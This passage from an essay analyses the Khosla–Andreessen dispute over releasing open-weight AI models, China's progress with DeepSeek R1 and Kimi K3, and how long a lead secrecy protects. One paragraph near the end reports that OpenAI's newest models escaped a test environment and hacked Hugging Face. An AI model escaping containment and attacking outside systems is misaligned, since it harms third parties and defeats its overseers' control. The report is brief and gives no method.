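People who work on AI safety and policy seem to have paid the exchange little attention. The journalist Robert Wright criticised LeCun that month in *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief* (2024), but his subject was LeCun's influence and general attitude to danger.

The clearest response came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* on the race to AGI, quotes Andreessen's passage about Swiss-cheese security, bribed cleaners and nightly downloads as a description of the labs. It omits the follow-up in which Andreessen called every part of his post absurd. The quotation is less unfair than the omission suggests, because Andreessen had said much the same about Chinese spies on other occasions and probably believed it. He was mocking the conclusion that the government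 should take over the labs.

Aschenbrenner largely accepts that conclusion. He thinks private companies cannot keep out a determined state without government help, and he wants isolated data centres with military-grade protection, security clearances and constant monitoring of staff. Andreessen had offered a similar list as a joke. Aschenbrenner also rejects the idea that secrecy has already failed. He argues that only a few dozen people need to know how a given breakthrough works, and that China was probably not yet making its most extreme efforts to find out.

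But he only partly supports Khosla. He writes that stealing GPT-4's weights would not help China much, but that model weights will matter once AI is far more capable. For now he is more concerned about research methods, which he thinks could be worth as much to China as ten times the computing power or more. If he is right, publishing a detailed paper on the next training method could do far more harm than publishing the weights of a 2024 model did.

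His version of the nuclear comparison is also better than Khosla's. He cites 1939 and 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing their fission research and most of them refused, because secrecy went against their habits as scientists. AI in 2024 was more like that period, when researchers in several countries were still publishing, than like a guarded weapons project in 1943.

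Dahlgren's brief cites Khosla for the argument that published weights help adversaries, but its source is a panel at the Hill and Valley Forum in Washington on 1 May 2024, where Khosla appeared with Senator Todd Young. Khosla was therefore making his case to politicians within two months of the quarrel. This gives Andreessen's charge of lobbying a little support, although speaking on a public panel is very different from lobbying for a ban.

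There is no good evidence that the exchange changed policy. American policy did become friendlier to open models, and *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), a conversation among people at Andreessen's firm, discusses why. Its summary names China's rapid progress as one cause and says that people had wrongly equated open source with nuclear risk, a comparison that Khosla and many others had made.

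## Has Khosla changed his mind, and what have events done to the argument?

Khosla has not withdrawn his objection to open release in any of his main interviews, talks or essays since the argument. In 2024 he stated the objection more precisely than he had on X. In three statements from 2025 and 2026, he talked about competition with China without mentioning open models.

### What he said in 2024

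Bloomberg Technology interviewed Khosla about Musk's lawsuit, so the interview took place at the end of February 2024 or later. CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI competition with China* quotes him as saying that "we should be open sourcing it and giving it to China". The transcript is almost certainly missing a "not". In the same sentence he called China one of several "bad nation states", and he then complained that they were already benefiting from state-of-the-art open source. He added that he was still "a big fan" of open source in almost all other areas, including AI that is not state of the art.

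On 1 May 2024 Khosla spoke at the Hill and Valley Forum, a gathering of Washington lawmakers and technology executives who are wary of China. Upstream's *AI in the Techno-Economic War with China* (2024) is a recording of the session. Its programme notes list about five minutes on open and closed models, the earlier question about open-sourcing the Manhattan Project, and a question about whether the United States should form a new one. Andreessen had sarcastically proposed something close to that two months earlier.

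In a talk at Stanford that probably came before the quarrel, Khosla argued that open-sourcing lets other countries benefit from a technology without changing their values or contributing anything of their own. *Vinod Khosla Shares Insights Into Future of Sino-American Tech Competition*, from the university's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), places the talk a few weeks after members of a House panel united in criticising TikTok. That best fits a hearing in March 2023, though a House committee also voted against TikTok in March 2024.

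In October 2024 Khosla told Semafor that the United States "shouldn't allow" companies to open-source state-of-the-art models, "but only state-of-the-art models". *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact* (Albergotti, 2024) records him applying the same rule to the Middle East, where he thought an American data centre was probably fine but technology still in development was not. He also said that outsiders can reverse-engineer some models, and that OpenAI's new reasoning model would not explain how it reached an answer because the explanation might contain hints about the technology. So he already saw that a closed model's answers can give something away.

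That December, Khosla answered Andreessen's charge that he was lobbying to ban open source. *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen* (Joaquin, 2024) reports him saying that he had been "lobbying to ban open-sourcing state-of-the-art AI models". He said he had started long before Aschenbrenner's essay of June 2024, and had talked to politicians of both parties and to the CIA over two years. Andreessen's accusation was therefore largely right, though he left out the words "state-of-the-art". Khosla's opposition to aggressive AI regulation is also harder to explain now, since he wanted a legal ban and not just restraint by companies.

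He did suggest a possible compromise in the same conversation. OpenAI had delayed its latest model by a month or two so that national security officials could vet it, and he thought this approach might let open-source AI coexist with national security. But he immediately added that he opposed giving cutting-edge technology to China. "I'd prefer it if they published their research and we didn't," he said.

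When Khosla limited his opposition to state-of-the-art models in later interviews, he was probably stating more clearly the view that Newcomer had paraphrased in broader terms in November 2023, not retreating from it. He was already writing about "state-of-the-art" AI on X the following March.

### What he said in 2025 and 2026

In his slides *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2025), Khosla ranks China above runaway AI as a danger and asks, "who's scarier, zuck or xi?" None of the slides deals with open models. In the summary of his essay of the same name, he argues that many competing AIs and widely spread development make a concentration of power unlikely. Andreessen and LeCun share this hope and treat it as a reason for open release. Khosla may think that several rival closed companies are enough to prevent such a concentration.

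In a March 2026 interview, Khosla said he agreed with "all of their policy on AI", meaning the Trump administration's, although he had said "mostly" a moment earlier (Fortune, *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be*, 2026). The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, so taken literally, his remark endorsed the policy he had lobbied against. But he was praising the administration's aggressiveness, and the interviewer did not ask about open models, so this general compliment is poor evidence that he had changed his mind.

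When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Khosla agreed with David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, that American policy was to blame for China's progress. He added that immigration policy was "scaring away brilliant talent", according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”*. His essay on the techno-economic war had already proposed a law to bring in technical talent. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, suits his argument because he earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

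Khosla's agreement with Sacks fits less well with a ban on releasing models. Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* that Sacks was defending "permissionless innovation" and attacking a proposal for federal agencies to approve models before release. Khosla's remark did not mention American weights, but this was not a retraction, because K3 was a Chinese release and he had always objected to American ones.

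His firm's investments fit the distinction he drew in 2024. Khosla Ventures has backed the Indian company Sarvam AI more than once, most recently in a funding round that valued it at $1.5 billion, according to AskFuzz, which cites the newspaper Business Standard. Sarvam has released two models under a permissive open-source licence, the Indian technology site CIOL reported. The larger has 105 billion parameters (roughly, weights), while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 27 times as many. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but Sarvam's models are clearly not at the frontier.

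### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

The first large shock came in January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights. R1 matched or beat several leading American models on important benchmarks at what investors understood to be a fraction of the cost, and American technology shares fell sharply (Nolan, 2025, *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’*). In a much-quoted post, Khosla's son Neal called DeepSeek a "ccp state psyop" meant to make American AI unprofitable (Fortune, 2025), but this is not evidence of what Vinod thought.

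OpenAI changed course within months. Sam Altman admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing models, and in August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. This moved its public position towards Andreessen's, but the two were cheaper alternatives to its best models. It kept those closed, so it still hadn't open-sourced a frontier model, which is what Khosla opposed.

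Kimi K3 came much closer to the frontier. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that it ranked third on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that its price was about a third of the Anthropic model's. Xinhua is Chinese state media, but American commentators gave the same ranking.

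American officials and companies attributed some of this progress to distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. In January 2025 Sacks said that OpenAI had evidence of DeepSeek doing this, according to Nolan's *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025). In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from its Claude models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would be hard to tell from an ordinary customer's use.

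The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, thinks distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He credits skilled engineering, and cites Moonshot's figure that changes to the model's design and training gave it about 2.5 times as much ability as the previous generation for the same computing power. American restrictions may also have pushed Chinese companies to become self-reliant, as Gordon (2026) suggests in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*. If so, the export controls that Khosla supported had a drawback he did not mention.

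### How much of a lead can secrecy protect?

Lambert estimated in July 2026 that the gap between the best American closed models and the best Chinese open ones had shrunk from six to nine months, a debated figure, to "say 3-5 months". If the estimate is right, that lead is roughly what an American company protects by keeping its weights private.

Suppose that Chinese laboratories would match a new American model by their own efforts after g months. If its developer publishes the weights after d months, they get an equally good model g − d months sooner than they otherwise would, or no sooner if d is larger than g. The lead that the United States gives up is therefore

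max(0, g − d).

If Chinese laboratories are four months behind, publishing a model immediately gives up a four-month lead, and publishing it after three months gives up one month. Publishing after six months gives up nothing, because Chinese laboratories already have a model as good by then.

The answer depends heavily on the estimate of how far behind China is. Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post, reported that K3 had cut the gap to "a matter of weeks". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

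| Source | Estimated gap | Lead lost by publishing at once | Lead lost by publishing after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | Weeks | Weeks | None |
| Interconnects, after K3 | 3–5 months | 3–5 months | None |
| Interconnects, range debated before K3 | 6–9 months | 6–9 months | 0–3 months |
| Amodei in Axios, cyber capabilities only | 6–12 months | 6–12 months | 0–6 months |

On most of these figures, a delay of six months to a year would remove most of Khosla's objection to releasing a particular model. But the calculation omits a good deal, including some points in his favour. The current gap exists while American companies mostly keep their best weights private. If they published every model at once, Chinese laboratories could start their next project from the American frontier and spend their computing power on getting past it. The loss might then grow with each generation instead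 of staying at four months.

A gap of a few months may also be more useful than it sounds. If a model is unusually good at finding security flaws, its developer can use the time to help others repair them before attackers have the same tool. Lambert, who favours open models and opposes heavy regulation of them, still values the gap for this reason. He calls it "an incredibly safe equilibrium" for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear. This argument applies to criminals and careless users as much as to the Chinese state.

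Other omissions weaken the case for secrecy. Keeping weights private does not stop distillation, so a company that sells access to its model may protect only part of its lead. Weights are also of little use at scale without chips. Scientific American reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of K3's launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A Chinese company with a copy of the best American model would have the same problem, which suggests that chip controls may protect more of the American lead than keeping weights secret does.

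### How Andreessen's firm responded

Andreessen compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. His partner Alex Rampell extended the comparison in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025), noting that the shock led to an expensive crash programme and eventually to the moon landing. On this view, the US should respond to a strong Chinese model mainly by building a better one rather than by hiding its own work.

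By October 2025 the firm sounded more worried. Anjney Midha, another partner, told a Fortune conference that among the most powerful open models "it's really China's game right now", with Mistral and a few small American models as exceptions. He also said the open-source ecosystem had accelerated the geopolitical race, and that this was "not looking great for the United States and its allies". Midha was conceding something to Khosla, who had warned that openness would help China compete. But he wanted more American open models, and predicted a wave of them within three to five months.

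Six months later his colleagues still thought China was ahead in open models. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, wrote that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools were using Chinese ones, even if American closed models led the world. They urged policymakers to "ban the bans", fund open research and let government agencies buy open products. Their main worry was that whoever supplies the models others build on will also shape the values in them. Khosla's argument starts from nearly the same point, that the leading country spreads its influence by exporting its technology, but Ramaswamy and Perault expect that influence to spread through open models.

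They blame some of the American lag on early hostility in Washington, which they say made open release look legally risky. The evidence for this is thin. Congress passed no ban, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the Biden administration left open-weight models out of its export rule because it judged their benefits outweighed the risks. Commercial incentives seem at least as important. Lambert thinks Chinese companies first released their models openly because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI already had paying customers it could lose to a free model.

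Andreessen's co-founder Ben Horowitz goes further in a16z's *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026). Its summary accuses Biden's team of having "played Manhattan Project with closed models", which is hard to reconcile with the export rule or with NTIA's advice to embrace open models. The summary also calls secrecy a delusion because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. Employees' nationality is not evidence that they pass on company secrets, so this argument is weaker than Andreessen's original one about poor security.

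### The dispute over Chinese models

Khosla and Andreessen argued about whether Americans should give their models away, but by July 2026 Washington was debating whether Americans should be free to use Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over stolen intellectual property, and *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Silicon Valley was debating a ban.

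The companies divided mainly according to what they sell. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose prices K3 undercut, were on one side and many of their customers were on the other, according to Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*. More than 200 start-ups and investors formed a "Little Tech Alliance" to oppose a ban. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the Chinese models "excellent" and said American companies should embrace them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*. Huang had an interest too, because Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models.

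Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, made an argument that Khosla had not made in 2024. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because competition from free models reduces the profits that closed laboratories spend on their next models. Lambert accepts this reasoning but welcomes the result, since it spreads AI more widely and gives people more time to solve its problems. Slower American investment is a drawback for anyone who wants America to win an AI race, but a ban on American open models would not prevent it, because the cheap competition is coming from China.

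An incident that same week gave supporters of openness a practical example. OpenAI disclosed that its newest models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's security team tried to respond, the American closed models' safety rules blocked its requests for help, so it used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is a single case, and a closed company could give trusted defenders special access, but it is a better illustration of how open models can help security than Andreessen's analogy with published source code.

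The administration that was threatening sanctions had also been encouraging American companies to release open models. Ramaswamy and Perault quote Sacks, its AI czar at the time, as saying that to win the AI race "we have to win in open source too". So even officials who shared Khosla's suspicion of China wanted more American open release, though not necessarily of the most capable models. *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that in August 2026 Nvidia was paying $6 billion to license the start-up Poolside's technology so that Nvidia could build an open-weight model to compete with DeepSeek's and Moonshot's.

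### Which man do these events favour?

Khosla can point out that the best models were still American and closed more than two years after the quarrel. If Anthropic's accusation is right, Chinese companies went to great trouble to collect the answers of American models, which suggests that they would have found the weights even more useful. There is also arguably more reason to avoid helping a rival who is only four months behind than one who is years behind.

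Andreessen can reply that American companies largely kept their best models closed, as Khosla wanted, without any law requiring it, and that China came within months of them anyway. This supports his conclusion that secrecy was pointless more than his reasoning, which was that spies were downloading everything nightly. If Lambert is right about K3, secrecy protects only a short lead even without theft, because Chinese engineers can build a nearly as good model themselves.

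We can't tell from events how far ahead or behind China would be if American companies had published their best models, since they didn't. Khosla wanted the United States to have better AI than China and more influence over the countries that use AI, but these two aims have turned out to conflict. Keeping the best weights private may help with the first, but Chinese companies have been gaining users around the world by giving theirs away. In December 2024 he said he would prefer the Chinese to publish while Americans did not, which is largely what has happened.
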